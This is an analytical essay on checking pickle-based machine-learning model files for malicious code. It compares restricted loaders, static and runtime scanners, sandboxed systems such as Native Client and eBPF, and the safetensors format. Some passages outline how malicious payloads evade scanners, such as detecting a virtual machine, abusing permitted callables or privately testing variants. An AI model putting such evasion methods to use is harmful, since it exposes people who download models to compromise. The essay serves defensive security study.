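Restricted loaders make little use of this advantage. The weights-only unpickler refuses an unlisted callable as soon as the file names it, whether or not the call would do harm, so it rejects some harmless models too. The refusal rate depends heavily on the sample. The unpickler refused only 1.8% of the popular text-generation models in *ShadowPickle*, but more than a third of Kellas and colleagues' harmless models.

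In practice, the tools differ more in what they can observe. Hamlen and colleagues compare the two mechanisms assuming both have the same information, and note that either may do better if they don't. They also distinguish a mechanism that lacks the computing power to work out the answer from one that can't observe the events that matter. A scanner on a website can't inspect the modules on a user's machine, however much computing power it has. The weights-only unpickler runs on the machine that loads the file, but it checks only names, so it can't distinguish a call to the replaced class from a call to the original.

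Running a file in advance doesn't guarantee that the result will hold on another machine either. Hamlen and colleagues count a test run as static analysis if it always ends with a verdict in finite time. A site that used ModelTracer would be predicting what a file does on other machines from what it did on the site's own machine. *ShadowPickle* tested a payload that does nothing if it detects a virtual machine, the simulated computer in which sites often run such tests. ModelTracer missed the payload when it was combined with a replaced module.

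Monitors are also limited, because they must stop an action before it happens. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time. A program declares that it has finished and later uses the resource again. By the time a monitor detects this, the service may have lent the resource to another program. Restricted loaders have a similar limit because they check between pickle instructions. Once they allow a call, they can't stop the function if it starts deleting files partway through its run. A monitor in the operating system could stop it, if it identified the request as forbidden.

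Checking in advance still has advantages. It doesn't slow the program down, and it finds a violation before there is anything to undo. One scan by a website can also warn everyone who might download the file, including people whose loaders have no restrictions.

### What a restricted loader leaves open

A restricted loader checks each instruction just before carrying it out, so for the files it loads, no separate parser can read the pickle differently. *ShadowPickle* tested a sample of 61 PickleCloak attacks on the weights-only unpickler, which stopped them all: three with unusual loading paths, one with an exception and 57 with gadgets. Liu and colleagues agree that loaders of this kind can block their attacks.

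But a restricted loader can only protect people who use it to open the file. PyTorch's restrictions don't protect someone who opens a Joblib file with Joblib's own load function. Liu and colleagues also report that NeMo turns the restrictions off so that its models will load.

An allowlist also makes the environment much easier to check, because extra packages matter only if they alter the permitted callables or the code they depend on. A static scanner with an allowlist has the same advantage, but only a tool on the user's machine can confirm that neither has changed.

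Neither kind of check helps if a permitted callable is dangerous. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall, but Liu and colleagues have since pointed to one. PickleBall's policy for the text-processing library flair lets a file import a function that can overwrite any file on the machine. The policy doesn't let the file call this function directly, but under certain conditions the file can trigger it through the BUILD instruction. This attack requires neither a misread instruction nor a replaced module.

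## What has sound checking of untrusted code required in other systems?

Today's pickle loaders have flaws, but web browsers and the Linux kernel have reliably checked untrusted programs for years. Native Client, WebAssembly and eBPF all do this by reading the code before running it. Researchers have also written machine-checked proofs that the checks in Native Client and WebAssembly are sound.

### Native Client and overlapping instructions

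Google built Native Client so that its Chrome browser could run ordinary machine code from any website. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, instructions vary in length and a program can jump to any byte. If it jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor reads the remaining bytes as different instructions. A checker that reads the program from start to finish might therefore miss instructions that will run.

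Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009), in *Native Client*, dealt with this by accepting only programs that follow strict layout rules. The main ones are:

- No instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary.
- If a jump's destination is written in the program, it must be the start of an instruction that the checker found by reading from the first byte onward.
- If the program computes a jump's destination as it runs, the instruction just before the jump must round the destination down to a multiple of 32. No jump may land between these two instructions.
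- The program can't change its own code after loading.

Suppose the program is at the start of an instruction that the checker has examined. The checker has also examined the next instruction, because it read them consecutively. If the program jumps to a destination written in the code, the checker has already confirmed that an examined instruction starts there. If it makes a computed jump, it lands on a multiple of 32, and an examined instruction starts at every such multiple because no instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary. The program can therefore never reach an instruction that the checker hasn't examined, so the checker only has to reject programs containing forbidden instructions, such as direct requests to the operating system.

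The processor's memory protection keeps the program's reads and writes inside its own area. To do anything outside that area, the program must use a fixed set of services for things such as memory, threads and messages to the browser. These services don't include opening files on the user's disk, and Google left out the usual functions for network connections.

These rules exclude almost all existing machine code, even when it is harmless, because ordinary compilers don't follow them, so developers had to recompile their programs with a modified compiler. On standard benchmarks, the recompiled programs were about 5% slower on average and between 2% and 58% larger. Users didn't have to trust the compiler, since the checker examined its output.

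The argument about S was sound, but the code that implemented it had bugs. Yee and colleagues found critical defects by testing early versions with random instructions and altered programs. More than 600 people then took part when Google invited outsiders to attack the system. The winning team reported 12 valid problems, some of them in the checker, according to Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009). Google concluded that none of the entries pointed to a fundamental flaw in the design. Native Client also had a second sandbox around the first in case the checker failed.

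### RockSalt's proof and what it left out

Google's checker was about 600 statements of handwritten C that mixed decoding instructions with enforcing rules. *RockSalt* (Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, 2012) presents a replacement checker, proved correct in Coq, a proof assistant. RockSalt accepts only instructions that don't jump, jumps whose destination is written in the instruction, and computed jumps paired with the rounding instruction. It recognises them with lookup tables that a program generates from a description of the instruction set. The rest of the checker is under 100 lines of C. On a program compiled from 200,000 lines of code, RockSalt took 0.24 seconds and Google's checker took 0.90.

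The theorem has the same form as the guarantee for a model scanner, including a condition on the environment. If RockSalt accepts a program, and the program starts with its code and data in separate areas and the processor's settings pointing to them, the program stays in the sandbox. The proof shows that after every one or two instructions, the settings and the code are unchanged and the next instruction is one RockSalt has checked. Two instructions are sometimes needed because a computed jump is safe only with the rounding instruction before it.

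Morrisett and colleagues relied on testing for two parts of their work that they didn't prove correct. They translated the checker from Coq into C by hand, then compared its results with those of Google's checker on more than 2,000 small programs. Their theorem also relies on a description of the x86 processor, which they wrote in Coq and tested against a real processor on over 10 million instructions. The description omits interrupts and multithreaded programs, although Native Client allows threads.

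Five years later, *SpaceSearch*, by Weitz, Lyubomirsky and colleagues, compared this description with an independent one. The two initially disagreed on 72.7% of the 15,255 instruction variants checked. The disagreements were traced to seven errors in RockSalt's description and one in the other tool. Most of the seven concerned flags, single bits that record facts about a result, such as whether an addition overflowed. Weitz and colleagues judged that the released checker was still "likely correct", partly because one of the errors dated from after its release. Errors in flags matter little to RockSalt's proof, since flags mostly affect which way a program branches and RockSalt checks both ways. The same errors could have been serious in a proof about the program's results.

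A proof also needs maintenance. According to a note in the project's code repository, gangtan's *CPUmodels*, later changes to the processor description broke the proof. Native Client itself is obsolete, though not because anyone refuted its design. Google announced that it would concentrate on WebAssembly, citing WebAssembly's support in several browsers and the low use of Native Client's portable version (Chromium Blog, 2017).

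### WebAssembly's types

WebAssembly is a language designed to be checked, so it doesn't need rules to make existing machine code readable. Like the pickle machine, it keeps values on a stack, but its programs can also contain loops and conditionals. A jump can only go to the start or end of a block that contains it, so a program can't jump into the middle of an instruction.

Before running a program, the browser reads each function once and tracks the types of the values on the stack, without computing the values. For example, the instruction that adds two 32-bit integers is valid only if the top two items are 32-bit integers, and it replaces them with one. If a program adds an integer to a floating-point number, the browser rejects it, even if the addition is in a branch that never runs. This avoids the problem in Rice's theorem because the browser doesn't have to work out which branches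 will run.

WebAssembly's *Type Soundness*, a page of the language's specification, sets out what this check guarantees. Every value has the type the check assigned to it, the program touches only memory it has defined, and the specification covers everything a valid program can do. The check doesn't establish that every memory address the program computes will be in range, so the browser stops the program if it tries to use one that isn't. A valid program may also run forever or overwrite its own data with nonsense.

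Watt, in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that WebAssembly's type system is sound, and built a verified type checker. The two main parts of the proof show that each step of a correctly typed program leaves it correctly typed, and that such a program never reaches a state for which the language has no rule. In the process, Watt found and corrected errors in the draft specification, including in its statement of the soundness theorem.

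The theorem applies to the WebAssembly language as specified. A browser translates WebAssembly into machine code, and a bug in the translator could break the guarantee without contradicting the proof. The theorem must also assume that functions supplied by the browser behave properly. The language is still growing, but its working group requires a formal specification of each addition, according to *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly* (2018). This makes it easier to extend the proof to new versions.

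### eBPF and programs that must finish

Linux uses eBPF to run small programs inside its kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. A faulty program in the kernel could crash the machine or take control of it. The kernel therefore checks every program when loading it, then compiles it to machine code, as *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes.

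The Linux kernel's *eBPF verifier* documentation describes a two-step check. The first step originally rejected programs with loops or unreachable instructions. In the second, the verifier follows every possible path through the program and tracks the range of values that each register, a small store for one number, could hold. Suppose a program reads a number between 0 and 255 and uses it to pick from a table of 100 items. The verifier rejects the program unless the program first tests that the number is below 100. On the path where the test succeeds, the range shrinks to 0–99, so the verifier can accept the access.

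Unlike the other two systems, eBPF guarantees that programs finish, because an endless loop could hang the kernel. Since version 5.3, the kernel has accepted loops if the verifier can follow them to the end. This takes a lot of computation. According to eBPF Docs, a loop that runs up to 100 times, with 20 instructions and a few branches, counts as a few thousand instructions toward the verifier's limit. That limit is one million, so the kernel rejects some harmless programs because they take too long to check. Version 5.17 added a kernel function that repeats a piece of code up to about 8 million times, as ebpfchirp explains in *Loops and Iterators in eBPF*. The verifier checks that code only once, because the kernel function ensures that the repetition stops.

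An eBPF program can call only functions on a list in the kernel, and the list depends on the program's purpose. Kernel developers have to consider the safety of each function before adding it, but they don't have to make it safe for every conceivable argument, because the verifier checks that the arguments are valid before the program can run.

The verifier's own code can still have bugs. CVE-2021-3490, disclosed in 2021, was an error in how it tracked the ranges of values through certain bitwise operations. An attacker could use it to make the verifier accept a program that read and wrote outside its permitted memory, and so run arbitrary code in the kernel.

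### How pickle compares

None of these systems has to predict everything a program will do. WebAssembly and Native Client programs can perform any computation that fits in memory, and can run forever, so pickle's computing power isn't what makes a sound check difficult. Judged by its instructions alone, pickle should be the easiest of the four to check, because it has no loops or jumps. Once a scanner has found the right pickle and decoded it as the loader would, it doesn't need Native Client's 32-byte rule or eBPF's search through every path.

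Native Client, WebAssembly and eBPF programs can reach the outside world only through functions that the system provides. A pickle file is harder to check because it can call almost any function on the user's machine, and most of those functions were written without hostile callers in mind. An allowlist limits which functions the file can call, but somebody still has to show that each permitted function is safe with any arguments.

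Pickle loaders could reduce that work by checking arguments too, as eBPF does. For example, a loader can easily check that a file contains as much data as it declares before rebuilding a tensor. Zhou found that the weights-only unpickler did not check this. Such rules would be harder to write for functions that take complicated objects as arguments, but plain model weights need few such functions.

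The three systems also guarantee relatively little. A Native Client program could display false information or waste the user's electricity without leaving its sandbox. The corresponding guarantee for pickle would be that loading a file calls only functions on a given list, with arguments that meet given rules. A tool can check this, but it can't check in general that a file is "not malicious". However, Native Client's sandbox still confines a program after the check, and a browser stops a WebAssembly program that tries to leave its memory, whereas a function called by an ordinary pickle loader can do whatever the user can do. The list for pickle must therefore be more trustworthy, unless people also load models inside a sandbox.

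All three checks happen on the machine that runs the program, as part of loading it. RockSalt's proof depends on this because it requires the processor to run the same bytes that RockSalt checked. With eBPF, the verifier and the permitted functions are also part of the same kernel, so a name on the list can't refer to code from an unrelated package. A scanner on a model-sharing site has neither advantage, and even the weights-only unpickler can't rule out a replaced module.

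Finally, developers write programs for these systems knowing that a checker will examine them. If Native Client rejected a harmless program, its developer could recompile it. But many pickle models date from before restricted loaders were common, and people who download them often can't ask the authors to save them again. Narrow rules are still practical for plain weights, since the weights-only unpickler accepts most popular text-generation models, but they are much less practical for libraries that save whole objects.

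### Why Python gave up marking functions as safe

Python's unpickler once had an allowlist. In version 2.2, before calling a function, it checked that someone had registered the function as safe or given it an attribute marking it as safe. *3.14.6 Security*, a page from that version's documentation, shows that the check had a large gap because it didn't apply to classes, although loading a file could run the code that sets up an object or cleans up after it. The page warned that it wasn't hard to trick such code into doing something bad, such as deleting a file.

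Python's developers removed the check in version 2.3, partly because nobody had audited it thoroughly. Van Rossum and Peters (2003) wrote in *PEP 307*, the design document for that change, that the check gave "a false sense of security" and that bugs in Python 2.2 made it easy to get around. They thought people were better off knowing that a format was insecure than trusting one that nobody had thoroughly examined. Making pickle secure would have taken far more time than the developers had put into it.

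This was a reasonable decision for a general format. Any library could mark its own functions as safe, so an audit would have had to cover every library and start again whenever one changed. The weights-only unpickler makes the audit much smaller by keeping one short list and refusing any function or class not on it. But van Rossum and Peters' objection still applies to it until somebody completes that audit.

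### Java leaves the list to each application

Java has a similar way of saving objects, and *JEP 415* (Riggs, 2021) calls loading untrusted data in this format "inherently dangerous" because the data determines which objects Java creates and what they contain. Java's developers kept the format and added filters. Before Java creates an object, it passes the object's class to the filter, which can accept it, reject it or leave the decision open. *JEP 290* (Riggs, 2016) also provides for limits on array size, nesting depth and the total amount of data, which help against files meant to exhaust the machine's resources. Java's developers planned the filters for Java 9 but also added them to versions 6, 7 and 8 (InfoQ, *Object Deserialisation Filters Backported from Java 9*, 2017).

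Riggs explicitly excluded from the project both deciding which classes to allow and fixing classes that are unsafe to load. A filter therefore enforces a list reliably but doesn't show that the list is sound. A developer can use it as a denylist, which will have gaps, or as an allowlist. *JEP-290*, from the documentation of the Java framework Helidon, describes a default that rejects every class the application doesn't list.

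Applications can set narrower filters than Java as a whole, because an application that expects a list of dates needs far fewer classes. Java 17 extended this by letting a program choose a different filter for each loading operation. PickleBall similarly derives a separate policy for each machine-learning library, but it also writes the list of what to allow.

### Microsoft removes BinaryFormatter

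Microsoft introduced BinaryFormatter in 2002 to save and load objects in its .NET programming platform. Microsoft's *BinaryFormatter security guide* states that BinaryFormatter "is insecure and can't be made secure" and compares loading a file with it to launching an unknown program. Developers could restrict which types a file could create, but Microsoft warned that an attacker might find a new way around the restrictions. Microsoft didn't promise to fix such bypasses and said that a fix might not be technically feasible. No setting could prevent a file from making the program hang or crash.

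Removing BinaryFormatter took several years. Microsoft left it out of the first version of .NET Core, its rewritten platform, but restored it in the next because customers had no easy replacement. In 2020 Microsoft published a plan to retire the feature, and it removed the working code from .NET 9 in 2024. Developers who can't switch can still install BinaryFormatter as an unsupported package, which has the same weaknesses.

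A reader of the announcement asked why Microsoft hadn't simply fixed the security problem. The announcement's author replied that the problem was the design, which lets a file specify what types of object the loader creates. Microsoft had considered whether minor incompatible changes could make the design sound, and decided they couldn't.

This is an engineering judgement about a format that had to keep supporting existing programs, and it doesn't prove that no restricted version could be sound. A loader that accepted only numbers and text would be safe from attacks that create dangerous objects, but it would no longer do what people used BinaryFormatter for. Microsoft also counted crashes and hangs as security failures, while PyTorch excludes denial of service from the protections of weights-only loading. People therefore disagree about whether such formats can be secured partly because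 they define "secure" differently.

Microsoft did find a safer way to read the old files. A new decoder returns their contents as plain records, with type names as text, and creates none of the objects the files describe. The application's own code then determines what to build from the records. A pickle reader could do the same for model files by returning each requested call as a record, without importing or calling anything. An application written to recognize PyTorch's description of a tensor could rebuild the weights itself, but it would need new code for every other kind of object it supported.

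## Is an unsound scanner good enough in practice?

Most security tools come without proofs. Antivirus programs miss some malware, but people run them because they catch a lot of it. Defenders of model scanning can likewise argue that today's scanners already catch many malicious files, while a sound check would require a long audit and would reject some models that people want.

### The case for imperfect scanning

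People who build program analysers have defended unsoundness in general terms. In *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) say that every realistic tool they know of for analysing whole programs has deliberate gaps. JavaScript's eval function, for example, runs text as code. An analyser could assume that eval might do anything, but it could then establish almost nothing about a program that uses it. So when a practical analyser can't work out the text in advance, it may assume that eval does nothing.

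Livshits and colleagues call an analyser "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly but leaves out specific features that experts know are difficult. They count security analysis among the uses that can tolerate such gaps. Their claim doesn't extend to type systems, so WebAssembly's sound type check is not a counterexample.

Xie, Naik and colleagues argue in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* that nobody can say whether soundness is worth having until they have estimated three things for a particular application: the harm from missed errors, the computing time, and the time users spend on the tool and its false alarms.

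For model files, the estimates seem to favour scanning. Scanning is fast. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) timed PickleScan at an average of 168 milliseconds per file, and a site can scan a file once for everyone who downloads it. Users don't have to change their code. Most of the malicious models found so far are crude. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) examined the 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues had collected to test PickleBall, and found that 18 of them did little more than print a message. They also knew of no public model designed to evade a tool that monitors it while it runs. This evidence is biased, though, because crude attacks are the easiest to find.

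Soundiness supports denylist scanners less than it may seem to. A soundy scanner would pass only files it could show to be harmless, apart from a short list of documented exceptions. Nobody could write such a list for a denylist scanner. Livshits and colleagues ask developers to state their tools' gaps clearly and measure how much those gaps matter in real programs.

### What Hugging Face, Protect AI and JFrog claim

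Hugging Face warns in its documentation page *Pickle Scanning* that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking that a file is safe. The company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and doesn't audit Python packages. In most cases it labels a suspicious model without removing it, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. A false positive therefore usually gives users a misleading warning but doesn't stop them from downloading the model.

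Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Its scanner treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe whatever the author intended, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. Under this policy, a warning about a harmless model can be correct, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether the model is malicious. The company says it is working to reduce false positives and false negatives.

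JFrog's scanner tries to judge what the code in a model file does. It extracts any code and checks, for example, whether a look-up function is fetching part of the model's own network or something dangerous. JFrog (2025) reports that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" by pickle scanning on Hugging Face were false positives, and says its own scanner eliminates these. It also counted more than 28,000 models with the milder label "suspicious", and thinks that so many warnings lead users to ignore the label. JFrog sells the scanner, and gives no figure for the malicious files it misses.

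Hugging Face now shows verdicts from JFrog and Protect AI alongside its own. In October 2025 it added results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs.

### How often scanners are wrong

Independent tests give very different error rates. Several groups have used Kellas and colleagues' collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. In their original test, ModelScan missed 9 malicious files (10.7%) and flagged 16 harmless ones (6.3%), while ModelTracer missed 40 malicious files (47.6%) and flagged no harmless ones. ModelTracer monitors only four system calls, related to starting programs, using the network and changing permissions, so it missed payloads that only read or wrote files.

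Digregorio and colleagues repeated the test but relabelled 21 malicious files as harmless because loading them doesn't compromise the machine. These were the 18 files that print something, one that crashes before its payload runs, one that produces code that nothing executes, and one that tries to run a missing script. They had already left out three payloads that work only on Windows and relabelled another file that did nothing malicious. The table shows their results with the 21 files counted as malicious and as harmless. RE-MOAT is their own tool, which also monitors models as they run.

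| Tool | Missed, if the 21 are malicious | Harmless files flagged or refused | Missed, if the 21 are harmless | Harmless files flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 8.8% | 6.3% | 8.5% | 12.7% |
| ModelTracer | 47.5% | 0.4% | 28.8% | 0.4% |
| Weights-only unpickler | 0% | 37.8% | 0% | 42.5% |
| PickleBall | 0% | 20.5% | 0% | 26.5% |
| Fickling | 0% | 37.8% | 0% | 42.5% |
| RE-MOAT | 26.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

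Both ways of labelling are defensible. If the list of forbidden actions includes running any code chosen by an attacker, a file that only prints a message is harmful. If the list includes only damage to the machine, the same file is harmless. RE-MOAT uses the second definition and has a perfect score under it, but misses a quarter of the malicious files under the first.

A scanner's measured false positive rate depends even more on which files are tested than on how they are labelled. Ohayon and colleagues found that PickleScan flagged about 7% of the harmless files in Kellas and colleagues' collection, but all 648 harmless files in a collection of their own. *DITTO* measured a false positive rate of 25.4% on a third collection of 697 harmless models, and the *ShadowPickle* study had found no false positives in 3,000 text-generation models. The rate varies with the libraries in a collection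 because some libraries use functions that scanners consider suspicious more often than others do.

### A classifier that learns from examples

*SafePickle* tries to avoid lists of callables. Ohayon and colleagues trained classifiers on 727 pickle files from Hugging Face, 648 harmless and 79 malicious. For each file, a classifier receives only the percentage of instructions of each type, such as REDUCE. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it took less than a millisecond per file.

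The study compares tools by their F1 scores. F1 combines the share of malicious files that a tool catches with the share of its warnings that are correct:

> F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

The random forest scored 90.01% on files held back from training, and five existing scanners scored between 7.23% and 62.75%. On Kellas and colleagues' collection, the same classifier had a reported score of 81.22%, compared with 76.09% for PickleBall and 86.79% for PickleScan.

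These comparisons overstate *SafePickle*'s advantage over the scanners. Its published detection rates correspond to a test on 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which the random forest caught 14 of the malicious files and raised 4 false alarms. By the formula above, F1 is 28/34, or 82.35%. The 90.01% figure is the average of this and a second F1 score, for recognising harmless files. The scanners' scores don't include a second part like this. The random forest still did better than the scanners on this collection.

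The result on Kellas and colleagues' files is harder to defend. The random forest caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones. For the 82 malicious and 255 harmless files the study lists, those rates give an F1 score of about 59%, well below the scores of PickleBall and PickleScan.

The classifier caught all nine test files that the researchers modelled on Liu and colleagues' attacks, in which other scanners fail to unpack the pickle. But it ignores the names of callables, so two files with the same mix of instructions get the same verdict, even if one calls a harmless function and the other a dangerous one. The file's author also controls the mix, and Ohayon and colleagues leave deliberately altered files to future work.

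### A million files, 100 of them malicious

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms if malicious files are rare. Suppose a site hosts a million files, 100 of them malicious, and ModelScan has the error rates that Kellas and colleagues measured. The result is roughly as follows:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 89 | 63,000 |
| Passed | 11 | 936,900 |

Only about one in 700 flagged files is malicious. If each check took ten minutes, an analyst would need 10,500 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, to check every flagged file.

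The assumed share of malicious files, 1 in 10,000, is not far from what surveys have found. Digregorio and colleagues confirmed 23 malicious files among 77,974 from Hugging Face, about 1 in 3,400. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found 41 among 105,000 recent uploads to the same site, about 1 in 2,600, and none among 40,000 models from two other sites. These are minimum figures, since a survey counts only the malicious files its tool detects.

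The scan still lowers the risk of loading a randomly chosen file. One file in 10,000 is malicious, compared with about 1 in 85,000 of those that pass. A company that loaded 1,000 random files would have a 9.5% chance of loading at least one malicious file without the scan, and a 1.2% chance if it loaded only files that had passed.

ModelTracer's zero false positives look much better in this setting, but 252 files are too few to show that its false positive rate is zero. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files would have about an 8% chance of flagging none of 252, and it would raise 10,000 false alarms on a million such files. ModelTracer's method comes from *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024), and Ali and Case report that 84% of the models it flagged in that study were harmless.

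### Watching what a model does

Both kinds of error should fall if a tool can observe a file's effects instead of guessing them from the names of callables. RE-MOAT does this with an allowlist of actions. Digregorio and colleagues designed it on the premise that models built with the same framework need much the same things from the operating system. Loading a model, for instance, requires reading its file but not contacting a remote server.

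The researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, recorded what each did, and checked by hand whether an attacker could abuse any of these actions. They made a separate list of actions for each framework and each phase of use, such as loading a model or making predictions with it. The lists are short, with 4 to 21 entries each. RE-MOAT treats any action outside the relevant list as suspicious.

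RE-MOAT detected all 31 test attacks, including four based on a weakness in Keras that wasn't yet public. In the survey of 77,974 files, it flagged 23, all of which the researchers then confirmed as malicious. They excluded another 10,815 files, mostly because the models needed software that wasn't installed, and they ran only the loading phase. They also didn't check the files that RE-MOAT passed, so the survey is good evidence that it produces few false positives but provides little evidence about how many malicious files it misses.

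Ali and Case built a similar tool, ModelShield, which compares a model's system calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. An ordinary sandbox also records many calls from the framework or other software. ModelShield removes much of this noise by labelling each call with the model operation that triggered it. It also runs the model on made-up input, because some payloads act only when the model makes a prediction. It detected all 29 published evasion techniques that Ali and Case tried.

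One of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found in the wild gave an outsider remote control of the user's machine. People had downloaded that model 108 times in the three days before the tool detected it.

Running a model takes longer than reading its file. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and at that speed one machine would need 142 days to scan a million files. A large site could handle this by splitting the work among many machines.

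But a test run isn't sound either, because a payload can wait for conditions that the test doesn't meet, as one in *ShadowPickle* did. Digregorio and colleagues say that RE-MOAT has no defence against attackers who try to evade monitoring. Ali and Case still recommend static analysis for payloads that don't act during the test.

### Do several scanners add up to a good one?

Scanners tend to miss the same files, as Liu and colleagues' tests of unusual loading paths showed. This weakens the common argument that any one scanner's failures are tolerable because it is only one layer of defence. If two scanners each missed 10.7% of malicious files and their misses were unrelated, only about 1.1% would get past both, but the share is higher when the scanners tend to miss the same files.

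In the eBay study *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of combining scanners. They created 135 types of test file, 70 malicious and 65 harmless, and scanned them with ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit, another open-source scanner. ModelScan classified 67 types, all correctly, but didn't finish analysing the other 68, which included 48 of the malicious types.

The other two scanners flagged all 48, so the combination made up for ModelScan's failures. However, ModelAudit alone flagged all 70 malicious types and 60 of the 65 harmless ones, and adding the other scanners changed neither number. If a file fails whenever any scanner flags it, adding a scanner can add false alarms but cannot remove them.

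On these files, the company could have done better with ModelScan alone by rejecting every file the scanner didn't finish analysing. That policy would have blocked all 70 malicious types and only 20 of the 65 harmless ones. The files were synthetic, so the numbers may not hold for real models, but the policy is free to adopt.

Layers help more if they work in different ways. JFrog describes a model that other scanners marked as safe, although it downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model. A filter on downloads could block the second model even if every scanner had passed the first. A sandbox that keeps a model away from passwords and the network limits the damage however the file passed the scan. Reports from users and researchers are another layer. In January 2025, researchers reported two malicious models that had got past PickleScan, and Hugging Face quickly removed them, according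 to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*.

A good sandbox and a restricted loader don't make the scanner more accurate, but a company that has both can tolerate a scanner that misses 10% of malicious files. A user who loads a file with Python's ordinary loader because the scanner labeled it safe has no other protection.

### Why the miss rate isn't a constant

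The hypothetical million files assumed that ModelScan would go on missing 10.7% of malicious files. Its actual results vary enormously:

| Malicious files | Missed by ModelScan |
|---|---|
| 84 in Kellas and colleagues' collection, mostly found on Hugging Face | 10.7% |
| 41 found among uploads from March to May 2026 | 71% |
| 133 that Liu and colleagues wrote using unlisted functions | 100% |

The files in Kellas and colleagues' collection had been public for some time, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that developers had already updated their scanners to catch such attacks. Of the 41 newer files, which come from Ali and Case, PickleScan missed 44%, Fickling 20% and ModelAudit 7%. These rates cover only files that ModelShield detected, so they exclude any file that every tool missed.

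A scanner's miss rate depends on the files it scans, and attackers choose their files. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling are free to download, so an attacker can test a file privately before publishing it, as Ali and Case assume in their threat model. If an attacker writes 20 versions of a malicious file, and each has an independent 10.7% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.893²⁰, or about 90%. If the attacker publishes only versions that pass, the scanner misses all of this attacker's published files, even though it catches most of the versions the attacker wrote.

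Unlike attackers, cracks in factory parts don't change in response to an inspection that misses 10% of them. Measuring the scanner on more old files would give a more precise figure for old files, but it wouldn't predict how well the scanner works against an attacker who has a copy of it.

Keeping a scanner's code private makes this kind of testing harder. Regular updates can catch a file that passed at first, though they often come late. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that let files in Keras's supposedly safe format run code. Protect AI, which had learned of the flaw through its bug-bounty programme, says its scanner flagged affected models before the disclosure. But Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face got new rules from Protect AI after the disclosure, and that other scanners on the site still missed such files weeks later.

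### Which decisions can depend on a scan?

Scanning works well for triage, or deciding which files to examine first. In the example above, a site could run only the 63,089 flagged files in ModelShield, which would take one machine about nine days at the median speed. This would remove most of the false alarms before an analyst had to check them. It wouldn't catch the 11 malicious files that the scanner missed, so the site should also run some of the unflagged files if it can.

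An unsound scanner also works against known malware. It can recognise exact copies of a known malicious file with little computation, and a denylist can catch many altered versions that call the same function. To avoid detection, attackers must find an unlisted function, although PickleCloak has made that much easier. A site that blocks most malicious uploads prevents harm, even if a determined attacker can still get through.

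A scanner's misses matter more when it decides which models enter a company's internal registry of approved models. Employees may load a registered model without any further check, so one miss can affect every team that uses it. In *Detecting AI Pickling*, a study for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Nice (2026) asked whether static analysis could serve as a "certification gate" for such a registry. Nice inserted malicious instructions into models saved in three ways, then examined them with Fickling, ModelScan, PickleScan and Python's own pickle disassembler. The tools could detect the insertions, but some flagged too many harmless models and others missed malicious files in particular formats. Nice concluded that relying on one tool to pass or fail models is "brittle".

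Average error rates are least useful for judging the risk of a targeted attack. An attacker targeting one company can find out or guess which scanner it uses, and needs only one file to pass. The figure of 1 in 85,000 applies to files chosen at random, not to a file the attacker chose. A scan can therefore be adequate for a student trying out popular models on a machine that holds nothing valuable, but inadequate for a bank that receives a model from an unknown supplier.

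Xie and colleagues predicted this division. They expected unsound tools to come first in almost every field, and people to accept the drawbacks of sound ones in areas such as security, where a single miss could be catastrophic. They also expected most sound tools to need a little extra information from users, because this can make a very hard analysis easy. PickleBall, for example, already requires users to specify the class of model they expect to load.

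## Would abandoning executable formats solve the problem?

Scanning pickle files is hard because they can call functions. Hugging Face's safetensors format removes this difficulty by storing only numbers and labels, which makes the weights safe to load. But a model also needs code to use its weights, and attackers in 2026 hid malicious code and instructions in other parts of the download.

### How safetensors works

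A safetensors file has three parts, according to the library's documentation, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*:

- The first 8 bytes give the length of the header, N.
- The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It gives each tensor's name, number type and shape, and the positions where its data start and end.
- The rest of the file is the tensors' raw data.

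The header can also hold free-form notes, but only as text. Nothing in the file tells the loader to import or call anything.

The documentation includes an example file with one tensor, a 2 × 2 table of 32-bit integers. The file's header is 60 bytes long and places the data at positions 0 to 16. Four 4-byte integers take up 16 bytes, so the positions match the shape. The whole file must therefore be 8 + 60 + 16 = 84 bytes long.

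The loader makes these comparisons for every file. Its source code, Hugging Face's *tensor.rs*, first rejects any header that is longer than 100 million bytes or runs past the end of the file. It then sorts the tensors by position and checks that:

- the first tensor starts at position 0;
- every other tensor starts exactly where the one before it ends;
- each tensor's length is what its shape and number type require;
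- the last tensor ends at the end of the file.

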